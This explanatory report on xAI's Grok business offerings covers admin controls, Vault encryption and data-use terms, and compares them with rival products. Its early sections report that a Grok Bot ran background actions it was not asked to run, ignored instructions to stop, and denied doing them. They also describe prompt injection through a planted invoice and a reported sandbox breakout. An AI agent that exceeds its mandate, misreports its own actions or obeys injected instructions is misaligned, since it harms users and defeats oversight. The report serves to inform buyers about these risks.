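A Bot that misreads an instruction may send an email or delete a file before anyone can correct it, whereas Grok's misreading of a contract does no damage until somebody acts on it. xAI's main safeguard is Auto Review, a second model that checks actions before they happen and can ask the employee first. It is on by default, but employees can turn it off unless an Enterprise administrator prevents them. xAI warns in *Approvals, security, and privacy* that approval "does not reverse work already completed", and advises customers to start with read-only tasks and drafts. A saved payment card needs particular care because a Bot can use it at checkout without separate approval for each purchase.

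Another danger is prompt injection, the use of text to give an AI system instructions that its user never intended. Suppose a Bot handles suppliers' invoices, and a fraudster sends one with a hidden instruction to forward last month's bank statements. A Bot with access to email might send them, whereas the worst outcome with a read-only assistant may be a strange summary.

xAI labels outside text as untrusted before the model sees it, and Auto Review compares actions with what the employee asked for. Enterprise customers can also run their own checks on what goes into the model. xAI says its defences "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk.

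The Israeli security firm Profero found a more serious version of the problem. קאהאן (2026) reported in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, on the news site ynet, that one malicious instruction was enough to break out of a Bot's isolated workspace and take full control of the server. An attacker could then steal browser cookies, get into connected email and calendars, and keep access without leaving a trace in the system's logs. Profero said it told xAI on 24 August, before the Enterprise release, and that the flaw had not been fixed more than 75 days and 240 software updates later. If so, xAI was selling Grok Bot to large companies as "secure by default" while it knew of a way to take over the server.

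Other problems have come from the product working as xAI designed it. In October, *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported that chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending had appeared in his company's Slack because his agents shared one cloud computer. xAI's documentation tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary. But the September announcement described a separate computer for each Bot, so anyone who had read only that would have expected the bank data to stay with one Bot.

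Easy sharing caused a similar problem with Grok Build, a tool for making small web apps. Kahan also reported a scan by another Israeli firm, Claroc, that found 37,571 live apps, of which 35,578 were open to anyone without a password. By default, anyone with the link could open an app, and outsiders could find the addresses in public records. Claroc estimated that about a tenth of the open apps held internal business or personal information. One listed more than 3,500 employees of a hospital chain.

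Bots can also start work that nobody asked for. In November, Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reported findings by Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at the security firm NewCore, that Grok Bot ran check-ins in the background, using connected apps without a prompt. The check-ins left no record in the chat, and employees couldn't stop them by telling the Bot to stop. When employees asked about the activity, the Bot's replies denied it. The Bot still requested permission before changing data in an app. NewCore reported the behaviour on 4 November, and eight days later xAI added a setting that lets team administrators turn off the check-ins, which remain on by default.

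## How does a company control who uses Grok?

An administrator first has to decide who can use the company's Grok, and Connectors and Bots have their own separate settings. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, updated on 27 October 2026, a business customer is fully liable for the employees and contractors it lets in. It must make sure they don't share their logins, and it must tell xAI in writing as soon as it learns that somebody has misused an account.

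### A small team in the console

The administrator of a 20-person firm does nearly everything from one page of the console. She buys the number and type of seats she wants, and they go into a pool. Then she enters her colleagues' email addresses and picks a type of seat for them, and xAI emails each person a link. Anyone who accepts gets a seat from the pool automatically. If the pool is empty, she has to buy another seat or take one back from somebody who isn't using it.

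xAI last updated these instructions in May 2026, so a team that buys seats through The X Subscription may find different names and steps.

A person needs the Billing Read-Write permission to buy or cancel seats, and Team Read-Write to invite people and to assign or revoke seats. A firm could give the first to its bookkeeper and the second to its office manager, who could then reassign seats but not buy more. Team Read-Write would also allow the office manager to add connectors. Everyone else gets basic read access to the team, which they need to share conversations with colleagues.

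Whoever creates a team becomes its first Admin, according to xAI's *Team Management*. To avoid typing invitations, an Admin can register the company's email domain and prove ownership by adding a code to the domain's DNS record, a public entry that only the owner can edit. Anyone who then signs up with a company address joins the team automatically, though they still need a seat to use its workspace. The company needs single sign-on, not just a registered domain, to control the login.

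### Personal and team workspaces

An employee with a seat has a personal workspace and a team workspace. In the team workspace, she uses Grok under the company's plan and shares conversations with colleagues.

When the administrator unassigns a seat, the employee immediately loses access to the team workspace and the seat goes back to the pool. She keeps her personal workspace, including any company work she did there by mistake, so a company should tell employees which workspace to use before they upload company documents such as contracts.

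xAI doesn't explain in its guide what happens to the conversations that a person leaves behind in the team workspace. Somebody who is about to leave should share anything that colleagues will need, and should do it before the administrator touches the seat.

### The Enterprise organisation

Enterprise customers get another level of control, which xAI calls an organisation. It groups several console teams, such as one for each department, and is tied to an email domain. According to SpaceXSI's *Organization Management*, anyone who signs up or logs in with an address at that domain automatically joins the organisation, as do any teams they create. If somebody in marketing starts a separate Grok Business team, it appears on the organisation's dashboard with its members and some general usage figures. Only organisation administrators can open the dashboard, which they can use to find inactive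 accounts. The individual teams still manage themselves.

The administrator also sets up single sign-on from this dashboard. She chooses the company's identity provider from a list that includes Okta, Microsoft's Azure AD and Google Workspace, then follows the instructions for that provider. The two systems exchange the technical details needed for the connection, and she matches the fields that describe each user. xAI tells her to test the connection after saving it.

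Once SSO is active, xAI enforces it across the whole organisation. An employee who chooses "Log in with email" and types her work address goes straight to her employer's login page. xAI advises customers to warn staff beforehand, mainly to avoid a rush of support questions.

People with email addresses outside the customer's domain still log in to Grok as they did before. If a contractor uses her own firm's address, the customer can't shut her out by disabling a login in its own directory, so somebody has to remember to remove her when the job ends.

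An outside address can also be useful in an emergency. OpenAI's *SSO for ChatGPT Business* suggests keeping an administrator account on another domain, so that someone can still sign in if the SSO connection fails. The same precaution should work for Grok, although xAI doesn't mention it.

SSO may cause problems for employees who opened personal accounts with their work addresses. xAI applies SSO to every address at the domain, so they would presumably need the employer's login to open those accounts too. An employee who leaves might then be unable to open the personal workspace that xAI says people keep when they lose a seat. Neither of xAI's guides covers this case, so anyone with private conversations under a work address would be wise to move them before the company switches to SSO.

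### Setting up SCIM in five steps

With SSO, the employer controls the login. With SCIM, the staff directory also determines which teams a person joins, what they may do there and whether they have a seat. xAI divides the set-up into five steps:

1. The administrator connects the directory to xAI and creates groups in it for Grok, such as "xai-engineering".
2. In the console, she creates as many roles as she needs and drags them into order of priority. A role called Member always stays at the bottom, for people who have no specified group.
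3. She matches each directory group to a role, using a separate xAI website.
4. She attaches teams, permissions and a type of seat to each role.
5. She checks a preview of the result and clicks "Activate".

SCIM then becomes the organisation's default way of giving people access. xAI warns that the change is "very disruptive", because users may lose or gain access.

This could easily happen in a company that has used Grok for a year. Managers will have invited people one at a time, and a few will have given someone an extra permission for a project that has since ended. Roles built from directory groups may not reproduce these arrangements. People who lose access will probably complain within the hour, but those who gain access to another department's team may never mention it, so the administrator should check the preview most carefully for unintended access. xAI explains how to change roles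 after activation but gives no instructions for turning SCIM off.

### An employee in two groups

Suppose Leila is a data scientist who also helps the finance department, so the directory lists her in both groups. The Data Scientist role comes with a seat and membership of the data science team. The Finance role comes with a seat, membership of the finance team and permission to buy more seats.

When a person belongs to several groups, the role with the higher priority applies. The administrator has put Data Scientist above Finance, so Leila, who belongs to both groups, joins the data science team and can't buy seats. If the order were reversed, she would join the finance team and could buy them. Dragging one role past another could therefore change the access of everyone who belongs to both groups.

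If Leila needs both teams, the administrator can create a third role with access to both, match it to a new directory group for people who do both jobs, and put the role at the top.

A year later Leila leaves, and the IT department removes her from the directory. The identity provider stops accepting her login, and SCIM removes her from Grok without anyone opening the console. xAI doesn't say how quickly this happens. With SSO alone, she couldn't log in again, but her seat would stay assigned and the company would keep paying for it until somebody noticed.

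An administrator may still have some work to do by hand. When a team removes a user, her API keys stay with the team. This prevents the company's software from breaking when a developer leaves, but if Leila copied a key, she could keep using it at her former employer's expense. An administrator should disable or replace any key she had. The administrator should also check her access to Grok Bot, because members sign in to it with Cursor accounts, which xAI's *Teams and enterprises* tells administrators to manage from the Cursor dashboard.

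### What the audit log records

A team's administrators can open its audit log in the console. SpaceXSI's *Security* describes the log as a list of users' interactions with xAI's API server. Administrators can search it by user, description or event number and narrow it to a range of dates. xAI gives the example of searching for "ListApiKeys", the request that lists a team's API keys. The log also covers administrative events, such as the creation of a key or a change to the team, so an administrator who notices an unfamiliar key can search for whoever created it.

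The log goes back 90 days, and administrators can export it, according to SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security*. xAI keeps security logs for 180 days and records of access to data for 365, but it doesn't offer those to customers in that document. A company with annual audits will need to save copies of its log. It can automate this with a request, described in xAI's *Management API Reference*, that returns a team's audit events.

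The log's coverage of the chatbot is less clear, because xAI doesn't say whether a question typed into Grok leaves an entry. Mistral AI's *Audit logs* gives more detail about the company's rival assistant, Le Chat. Each entry records the time, the event and who was responsible, and one of the examples is the deletion of a conversation. An investigator who suspects an employee of deleting chats would know to check that log, whereas a Grok customer would have to ask xAI or run a test.

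### Can an employer read the chats?

If a company's software uses the API, a team can turn on request logging for an API key and read the full text of each request and answer in the console. It can't do this if it has chosen zero data retention (ZDR), under which xAI doesn't store requests or answers.

xAI gives no such clear answer about the chatbot. In its guides for administrators it describes seats, usage figures and the audit log, but no screen for opening somebody else's conversations. Nor does it promise employees that their employer can't see them. SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs*, which dates from February 2025, covers only review by xAI's own staff, in cases such as security incidents and suspected misuse.

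Under the contract, the company, not xAI, owns what its staff type and what Grok answers. If either side suspects a breach of the usage rules, both must cooperate in an investigation, which can include handing over logs and records. An employer might therefore be able to get an employee's conversation from xAI even if the console doesn't provide access to it, so employees can't count on the team workspace being private.

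OpenAI and Anthropic answer the question directly, and their answers differ:

- On ChatGPT Business, usage statistics don't let administrators read members' chats, and OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* adds that the plan has no data export. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can use what OpenAI calls the Compliance API, which gives them control over workspace data through software and helps regulated firms meet their logging and audit duties.
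- On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the customer's Primary Owner can request an export that may contain employees' conversations and uploaded files, according to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*.

A bank that has to keep records of what its staff write needs to know whether it can retrieve their chats, and so does a company that has promised not to monitor its employees. Either should get xAI's answer in writing before assigning seats.

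### What rivals include in the cheaper plan

ChatGPT Business includes SSO at no extra charge. xAI offered it only with Enterprise in June 2026, according to SpaceXAI's price list. New teams could get SSO without Enterprise only after the company introduced Premium seats in October.

It's unclear whether the original Grok Business plan includes SSO. On its security page, xAI offers SSO to "Business Tier accounts" without defining the term, but in the guide it updated on 10 October, the only way to set up SSO is through an Enterprise organisation. It's safer for existing customers to assume they don't have SSO until xAI shows them where to turn it on.

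| Control | Original Grok Business plan | Grok Enterprise | ChatGPT Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Enterprise only, according to the set-up guide | Yes | Yes |
| SCIM | No | Yes | No |
| Domain verification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Custom roles | No | Yes | No, only a fixed set |

For a firm of 20, the lack of SSO is more serious than the lack of SCIM. When someone leaves a firm that uses ChatGPT Business with SSO, disabling their work login also stops them from logging in to ChatGPT. On the original Grok plan, an administrator has to remember to remove the person's seat, and until that happens, the former employee may still be able to search the company's files. Without SCIM, administrators have to remove people by hand, but this takes a few minutes a month at a firm that size, and ChatGPT Business customers have to do it too. A company with thousands of staff can't rely on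 manual removal, but it would probably need an enterprise plan from either supplier anyway.

OpenAI also reserves some controls for its larger customers. A ChatGPT Business administrator can't switch off shared links for the whole company or force employees to move or delete personal accounts that use a work address. She can invite many people at once by uploading a spreadsheet, according to OpenAI's rollout advice. In xAI's instructions for Grok Business, the administrator types in the addresses.

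Grok users have to sign in to each connector themselves. On Anthropic's Team plan, a Claude administrator can approve a connector once and give it to chosen groups through the identity provider, and Anthropic says employees then have it the first time they log in. xAI's instructions for Grok don't include this option.

By June, xAI had extended its audit controls to the cheaper Grok plan, at $30 a seat, while Mistral AI provides audit logs only on its Enterprise plans. A small firm without SSO can at least use the log to check whether a former employee's account is still active, if someone looks within 90 days.

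## What does Enterprise Vault separate and encrypt?

A diagram in xAI's launch post shows two routes that a request to Grok for a financial forecast can take. On the default route, Grok reaches the company's data through "the shared consumer stack". On the Vault route, the company has an isolated data plane, where Grok stores and retrieves all its data independently of the consumer system.

In Grok Business, and in Grok Enterprise without Vault, software separates customers from other users. It checks who is making a request and returns only what that person is allowed to see, so a mistake in the check could expose one customer's files to another.

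xAI does more for these customers than check their identity. In a data processing addendum that took effect on 22 September, SpaceXSI (2026) promises to encrypt each customer's stored content with keys used only for that customer. Only automated services handle the keys, and employees have no access to them. Ordinary customers therefore have separate keys already, but xAI holds them. What Vault adds is separate systems and a key that the customer can withdraw.

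### A data plane of its own

A company with its own data plane would keep its chats and uploaded files in storage that consumer Grok doesn't use. If xAI released a faulty update that let people open strangers' conversations, the fault couldn't expose a Vault customer's conversations as long as the consumer app had no connection to that storage.

Other parts of the service may still be shared, since xAI hasn't said that Vault customers get their own system for accounts and logins. An intruder who took over an administrator's account might still be able to give other people access.

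VentureBeat went further than xAI and wrote that Vault provides "physical and logical isolation" from the consumer infrastructure. Physical isolation means separate machines, while logical isolation can mean separate databases and keys on machines shared with other customers. Techzine wrote of "dedicated infrastructure", which also suggests separate machines.

xAI's own words support only the logical half. It promised a "dedicated data plane" and data "isolated from all other customers", and a supplier could truthfully say both about separate databases on shared hardware. The word "physical" seems to be VentureBeat's own. Its reporter had asked xAI for more information and was still waiting for a reply when the article appeared. In another respect xAI promised more than VentureBeat reported, because "all other customers" includes other companies with Vault as well as the consumer service.

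It's also unclear whether Vault customers share the chips that run Grok's models. xAI's caption to the diagram covers where Grok stores and accesses data but doesn't mention the model. Reserving enough chips for one customer would probably cost far more than reserving a database, so a buyer should assume that the models run on shared chips unless the contract says otherwise.

Vault's isolation may not cover newer features. xAI offered Vault for use with grok.com eight months before it opened Grok Bot to Enterprise customers, and Bots reach most connected apps through Cursor's servers. A company that buys Vault and then turns on Grok Bot could be sending its data outside the isolated system.

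### Encryption inside the application

An online service can encrypt data at several points. Encrypting traffic keeps anyone listening on the network from reading a question on its way from an employee's laptop to Grok. Encrypting a whole disk protects the data if someone steals the disk. Neither helps much against an intruder already inside the service, because the system decrypts the data for any program with permission to read it.

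According to SpaceXSI's security page, xAI keeps customers' archive data in S3, Amazon's storage service, which encrypts the stored data with keys that Amazon manages. A program with the right login gets readable data back without handling a key, and so would someone who had stolen that login.

With application-level encryption, Grok's software would encrypt the text before sending it to storage. Anyone who copied the database or a backup would need the key to read the text. Google Cloud's developer guide *Envelope encryption* notes that a service can encrypt at both the application and storage layers, so Vault's encryption doesn't have to replace the encryption xAI already uses.

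It's hard to tell how much Vault adds. The keys for each customer in xAI's addendum sound like application-level encryption, so customers without Vault may have some of that encryption too. The Amazon keys on the security page are clearly for storage encryption. Both descriptions could be accurate if xAI encrypts content twice or handles archives differently, but a buyer should ask which content Vault encrypts that the ordinary service doesn't.

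Encryption complicates search, because software can't look for words or meanings in encrypted text. It has to decrypt the text first or use an index that it can read. According to Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, Gemini Enterprise customers who store their key in an outside system must keep it reachable more than 90 percent of the time, or new documents may be slow to appear in search results.

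### How a customer's key protects a document

Companies that offer customer-managed keys usually use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the document and another encrypts the first key. xAI hasn't published Vault's design, so Vault may work differently.

Suppose a drug company uploads a clinical trial report to an AI assistant. The company has created a master key in a key management service, an online system that stores keys and uses them on request. It has given the assistant's provider permission to request encryption and decryption with that key.

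1. The provider's software creates a random data key for the report and encrypts the report with it.
2. The software sends the data key to the key management service, which encrypts it with the company's master key and sends it back. Engineers call this wrapping the key.
3. The software stores the encrypted report together with the wrapped data key. It doesn't store the plain data key.
4. When an employee asks about the report, the software sends the wrapped key to the service. If the provider still has permission, the service decrypts the data key and returns it.
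5. The software uses the data key to decrypt the report, and the assistant can read it.

The provider stores the report encrypted with a data key, along with the data key encrypted with a master key. Reading the report requires first decrypting the data key with the master key. The master key never leaves the key management service, so the provider can use it without having a copy.

The second key makes the method practical for large files, because Google's service accepts no more than 64 kilobytes at a time. That is enough for a data key but too little for most reports. One master key can protect any number of data keys. Google recommends using a new data key each time the software writes data, and advises against using the same one for two users.

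If the drug company withdraws the provider's permission, step 4 fails. The provider still has the encrypted report but can no longer read it. The same is true of copies that the company can't find or delete itself, such as backups, if the provider encrypted them under the same key.

The customer can see in its own cloud account when the provider has used the key, but this log is a poor record of who read what. In OpenAI's system, Enterprise Key Management (EKM), the log is likely to have far fewer entries than there are messages. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains that OpenAI keeps data keys in memory for a time to avoid contacting the customer's key service for every message.

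xAI could have made different choices at several of these steps. It could use one data key for each document, or one for everything a customer writes in an hour. "Customer managed" also leaves open where the master key is. It may be in the customer's own cloud account, or in an account of xAI's with a switch that the customer controls. The first is safer for a customer that wants to be able to cut off xAI without xAI's help.

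### What the key can't do

Grok has to read a document to answer a question about it. Under the usual method, the provider's software decrypts the text and passes it to the model, so the provider's systems contain readable text while the model works. An intruder who controlled that software could use it to decrypt more documents until the customer noticed and withdrew the key.

SpaceXSI's own checks may also need readable text. Besides the occasional reviews by its staff, the company says it may run automated safety tools on business customers' content. It hasn't said whether Vault changes either practice.

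Some suppliers also try to protect data during processing. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes confidential computing, in which the hardware prevents the machine's operators from reading a running program's memory. Cohere provides a certificate with every answer so that the customer can check the protected system and its code. xAI has not announced anything similar for Vault.

Withdrawing a key also takes time to work. At OpenAI, the assistant can keep using data keys already in memory until they expire, which takes up to about an hour. Withdrawing a key doesn't affect text that has already left the system. If an employee pasted Grok's summary of the trial report into an email on Monday, the email would still be readable after the key was withdrawn on Tuesday.

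An encryption key also doesn't correct mistakes in file permissions. If a salary spreadsheet were accidentally shared with all employees, Grok would still decrypt it for any employee who asked.

Customers also take on the risk of destroying their own data by accident. OpenAI describes data as "shredded" once a customer withdraws its key, and says the only remedy is to start a new workspace. A customer that only wants to stop managing its own key must also start a new workspace, and loses access to its old conversations. Before creating a key, a company should decide who is allowed to delete it and make sure that no one person can do so alone.

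### How rivals handle keys

Vault's main rivals in 2026 also offer customer-managed keys. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all provide them to larger customers, and have published much more than xAI about how they work.

OpenAI supports encryption keys held in the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers with a named account representative. The master key can also be in an outside system connected to one of these clouds. Customers who use these keys lose a few features, including apps that sync their data into ChatGPT.

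Anthropic works with the same three clouds. According to its *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the key can protect a team's chats, projects and files. Anthropic's main guide, *Customer-managed encryption keys*, warns that a customer can't remove or replace a key after attaching it, and that the key protects only what people write from then on. A company that attached a key after using Claude for a year would therefore still have that year's conversations under Anthropic's key.

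Some data stays outside the customer's key even after that. In June 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* listed temporary copies in memory, data Anthropic keeps for less than 24 hours, and audit logs. The logs are left out so that a customer that withdraws its key in an emergency can still read the record of what happened.

Google gives its customers the most time to change their minds about revoking a key. Gemini Enterprise stops serving data within 15 minutes of losing access to the key, but the customer has 30 days to restore access before Google deletes the data. After access is restored, the assistant can take up to 24 hours to start working again. Google also says it maintains a "logically isolated instance" of the data for a customer that registers a key, so xAI isn't the only company that combines keys with isolation.

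| Product | Where the customer can keep its key | After the customer withdraws the key | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok with Enterprise Vault | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud, or an outside system linked to one of them | Data unreadable, usually within an hour | None for a permanently withdrawn key |
| Claude Enterprise | Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud | Data unreadable within about an hour | None if the customer deletes the key |
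| Gemini Enterprise | Google Cloud, or an outside system linked to it | Service stops within 15 minutes | 30 days to restore the key |

xAI hasn't said whether a Vault customer's key protects Grok's index of SharePoint content, which could contain some of a company's most sensitive text. In Gemini Enterprise, most connectors to Google's own services don't support customer-managed keys, and OpenAI's ban on synced apps also affects connectors.

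### Where the data is

VentureBeat compared Vault to OpenAI's encryption and regional storage. The encryption comparison fits, but xAI didn't mention regions in its launch post and hasn't since published any option to choose a storage region for Vault.

In its data processing addendum, xAI reserves the right to process personal data anywhere that it or its suppliers operate. API customers can use a separate address for processing in the United States if they pay 10 percent more for tokens. According to SpaceXSI's guide *Regional Endpoints*, this address supports only two models and excludes Files, Collections and tools such as web search. xAI warns that the US address is "not, by itself, a comprehensive data-residency guarantee". The guide covers only the API, not where chats go when a company's staff use Grok in a browser.

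Rivals offer more choice, with exceptions that a buyer has to look for:

- OpenAI lets Enterprise customers pick a storage region when they set up a new workspace, according to OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*. The cheaper ChatGPT Business also offers a choice, but OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* adds that the company keeps a temporary copy of every prompt and answer in the United States.
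- Google requires Gemini Enterprise customers with their own key to use its US or EU regions. Some models don't run there. Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions* says that an EU administrator who turns on Gemini 3.6 Flash has to accept that Google will send the traffic to its global region.
- Anthropic offered customer-managed keys only in US regions in June 2026, which ruled them out for a company that needed both its own key and European storage.

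Microsoft has a service called Customer Key for data in Microsoft 365. Microsoft also lets Copilot customers store data in any of 27 countries, and has added processing within a country's borders "under normal operations". The storage location can depend on the employee as well as the company. If employees in Paris and New York ask Copilot about the same Teams meeting, Microsoft stores each conversation in the location of the employee who asked.

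The words "under normal operations" matter. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, a post on an independent blog, explains that Copilot can process EU customers' requests outside the EU when demand is high, unless an administrator turns this off. A company with a legal duty to keep data in Europe should ask any supplier both where it stores data and where it processes it.

### What xAI has and hasn't published

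Nearly a year after the launch, xAI has published little more about Vault than the names of its parts. In June 2026, SpaceXAI listed all three parts as features of Grok Enterprise and no longer called them an add-on. Every Enterprise customer may now get Vault, or the list may only have been shortened, so a customer can't be sure it has Vault until xAI confirms it.

SpaceXSI has an outside audit and says it complies with SOC 2 Type 2, a standard under which an independent auditor tests a company's security controls over a period of months. Customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see the details, and under the addendum xAI may give them a summary instead. xAI doesn't say publicly whether the audit covers Vault. An outside firm also tries to break into xAI's main application at least once a year.

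Administrators also have no public instructions to follow. SpaceXSI's guide to managing an Enterprise organisation, updated in October, explains SSO and SCIM step by step but has no section on registering a key.

| Question | What xAI has published about Vault |
|---|---|
| Price | None |
| Regions | None |
| Supported key services | None |
| Separate computers for running the models | Nothing either way |
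| Effect and speed of withdrawing a key | Nothing |
| Outside audits | SOC 2 Type 2 for the company, with no public statement that it covers Vault |
| Named customers | None in the launch post or on the June product page |

xAI may answer all of these questions in private, and a company that needs Vault will be negotiating with its sales team anyway. Such a company should also ask for a trial workspace. OpenAI tells its customers to practise withdrawing a key in one, because doing it in a live workspace would destroy real data. A Vault buyer could upload a few files, connect a SharePoint site, disable the key, and time how long Grok can still quote from each of them.

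## What does xAI promise about customers' data, and has it kept its word?

In the launch post for Grok Business, xAI told companies, "Your data stays yours: no training on it, ever." Nobody has published evidence that xAI broke this promise with a business customer's chats, but xAI publishes nothing that would let an outsider check. The contract is also narrower than the promise in the post. In July 2026, a researcher found that xAI's coding assistant was copying developers' entire projects to xAI's storage, which gave customers a good reason to ask what its software sends.

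### From "ever" to the contract

SpaceXSI's enterprise terms of June 2025, six months before the launch, ruled out training on customers' questions and Grok's answers. The May 2026 version covered Grok Business by name and promised unconditionally not to train any AI system on these questions and answers. The current version, dated 27 October, makes the promise "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". This condition may be older than October, because ConductAtlas' *License to xAI to Use User Content* (2026), part of an archive of companies' terms, records another version dated 14 August.

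The condition may mean only that a customer can choose to allow training. The word "disclosures" is more worrying, because xAI could argue that it may train on some content as long as it tells customers first. xAI hasn't explained what it means. A large company can ask xAI to remove the words from its contract, but a team that signs up on the website has to accept them.

Other changes in October favour customers. xAI again explicitly promises not to use their content to develop new products, a promise it made in June 2025 but left out in May 2026. It can still use de-identified data for any lawful purpose, but it must now anonymise the data irreversibly and ensure that the data reveals none of the content.

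The promise not to "ever" train on customers' data has always had an exception for customers who agree to it. SpaceXSI's enterprise FAQ says the company may sometimes offer free credits in return for permission to train on a customer's data. An administrator who sees such an offer should find out what it covers before accepting. The data processing addendum has no separate clause on training, but it commits SpaceXSI to processing personal data only on the customer's documented instructions.

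xAI can also rewrite the promise. Under the May terms, it could change the contract at its sole discretion, and it undertook only to make reasonable efforts to give 30 days' notice of important changes.

If xAI broke the promise, a customer could claim damages. The contract normally caps them at the previous 12 months' fees, which would be $7,200 for 20 people at $30 a month each. The cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality, and customers' content counts as confidential. But a customer can't recover lost profits unless xAI was grossly negligent, committed fraud or acted wilfully. The customer would also have to find out about the training, which would probably be the hardest part.

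### Training, storage and access

Storing chats, training on them and letting staff read them are separate practices, so a promise about one doesn't cover the other two. For example, a provider can store a chat for years without training on it, and its staff can read a chat an hour before the system deletes it.

| | Does xAI train on it? | How long does xAI store it? | Can xAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
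| API, standard | Only with the customer's explicit permission | 30 days, with exceptions | A limited number can, for example in investigations |
| API with zero data retention | No | Until it delivers the answer, and never more than an hour | Not afterwards, because nothing is left |
| Business or Enterprise seat | No, subject to disclosures and the customer's settings | No published default for saved chats | A limited number can, for example in investigations |

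The storage period for content from a seat is hard to establish. On its security page, SpaceXSI states the 30-day rule for API requests, but the contract applies it more widely. Under the May terms, xAI had to delete all content within 30 days of the end of "the interaction or session". It could keep content longer if the order form allowed it, the law required it, or xAI needed it for safety or an investigation.

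Taken literally, this means an employee who had a conversation with Grok in early March would lose it in April. That would be odd for an assistant that offers saved chats and shared links. It's also unclear when a session ends if she can reopen the chat at any time.

The October terms now let xAI set a different retention period for saved chats in its documentation or in a notice inside Grok, and let customers choose one with xAI's self-service tools. SpaceXAI listed "custom data retention" as a feature of Grok Business in June. In the addendum, xAI leaves the period to the customer's discretion and says it typically completes a deletion within 30 days of a request.

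Grok therefore probably keeps a saved chat until somebody deletes it or the customer's chosen period runs out. But xAI hasn't published a default, and the 30-day rule still applies unless somebody has set another period. A company that must keep records should save its own copies. A company that wants its chats deleted should set a period and check that an old chat is deleted on time.

xAI offers zero data retention (ZDR) for the API and for Grok Build when developers run it from the command line, so it doesn't help ordinary office staff. It also disables many of the features that make a chatbot useful at work, including uploaded files, Collections and conversation history stored by xAI. xAI advises most customers not to use ZDR, and an administrator has to delete the team's stored files and collections before turning it on.

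xAI says in the FAQ that a limited number of authorised staff may review data "when legally required". But the contract lets xAI process content to prevent fraud or abuse and for "safety or compliance operations", even when no law requires it.

Staff with access to customers' data sign confidentiality agreements, and xAI checks their backgrounds where the law allows. It also replaces customers' identities with codes. The codes presumably don't hide names inside the text, so a reviewer who opened a draft contract could still see who the parties were.

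Under a clause added in the October terms, xAI may also share customers' confidential information with serious potential buyers or investors who need it for a proposed deal and agree to keep it secret. Customers may share xAI's confidential information on the same conditions. The clause is mainly useful for things like contracts and prices, but it doesn't exclude customers' chats.

### The ban on personal data

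Since at least May, xAI's enterprise terms have required customers not to intentionally submit personal data except through the API with zero data retention (ZDR), a rule most offices would find almost impossible to follow. In the addendum, xAI tells customers more bluntly not to send any personal data to its "non-ZDR Services."

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, even just a name and a work email address. A recruiter who pastes a CV into Grok breaks the rule, and so does a salesperson who asks it to summarise a client's messages. Yet xAI sells seats for this kind of work. In June it advertised connections to Salesforce and HubSpot, which are built to store information about people, and search across a company's emails.

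xAI softened the penalty in October. Under the new terms, sending personal data by another route is a material breach only if the customer has chosen ZDR. But the addendum, which dates from September, still treats it as a material breach for everyone, and the addendum takes priority when the two conflict. A customer may also have to cover xAI's losses if somebody sues over data that shouldn't have been there.

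xAI probably wrote the rule for software companies that use the API and never adapted it for office staff. In the same addendum, it accepts that chats may "incidentally" include sensitive information such as health details or political opinions, and it describes how it protects them. Even so, the May terms applied the rule to Grok Business by name. A company that wants to connect its email should ask xAI to waive the rule in writing, and a European company should ask its lawyer first.

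The conditions for American patient records are stricter. A customer must sign a business associate agreement and send the records through the ZDR API. US health privacy law (HIPAA) requires this agreement when a supplier handles such records for a hospital or insurer. xAI asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire and says it can help "under some circumstances". A hospital would break the contract if a nurse pasted a patient's notes into Grok using a $30 seat, even though "HIPAA" appears at the top of xAI's product page.

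### Consumer Grok has different rules

VentureBeat reported at launch that, according to xAI, all versions of Grok met the main compliance standards and "user data is never used to train models". xAI's launch post limited the no-training promise to business customers, and the claim is wrong for consumer Grok.

xAI's consumer privacy policy, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, allows the company to use people's questions, files and answers "to develop and improve our Service and to conduct research". Consumer Grok also has a setting called "improve the model". If it is on, xAI may use Build mode sessions on grok.com, including data from the apps that people create there, to improve its products and models.

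xAI's role under European law also differs between consumers and businesses. In its privacy notice for Europe, xAI names itself the controller of consumers' information, the party that decides why and how to use it. Under the business contract, the customer is normally the controller and xAI is a processor, which has to follow the customer's instructions.

The difference affects companies whose staff have both kinds of account. An employee who pastes a draft contract into her own free account gives it to xAI under the consumer rules, even if her employer pays for a seat for her. xAI doesn't specify which rules cover the personal workspace that comes with a seat, so it's safer to assume the consumer rules do.

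Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published its report in December 2025, the month of the launch. The report scored xAI on what it had disclosed about how it built its models, and xAI got zero on all 20 questions about training data. Stanford found no list of data sources and no outside organisation with access to the data. It also gave no credit for the privacy policy, because the policy doesn't directly state whether and how xAI uses people's chats to build models.

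The low score for disclosure means that a business customer had to take xAI's promise about training on trust. If an outside body could inspect the training data, it could at least look for customers' material. The score is not evidence of misuse, though, and the report is a year old.

### What SOC 2, GDPR and CCPA show

xAI advertises compliance with SOC 2, GDPR and CCPA, which VentureBeat and Techzine both passed on at launch. Only SOC 2 involves a standard report from an outside auditor.

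xAI claims both types of SOC 2 report: Type II, the test of controls over several months, and Type I, for which an auditor looks only at whether a company has designed suitable controls, such as a rule that staff lose access when they leave. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, but the company chooses whether to include confidentiality and privacy, so a buyer has to read the report to learn whether the auditor looked at anything close to the training promise.

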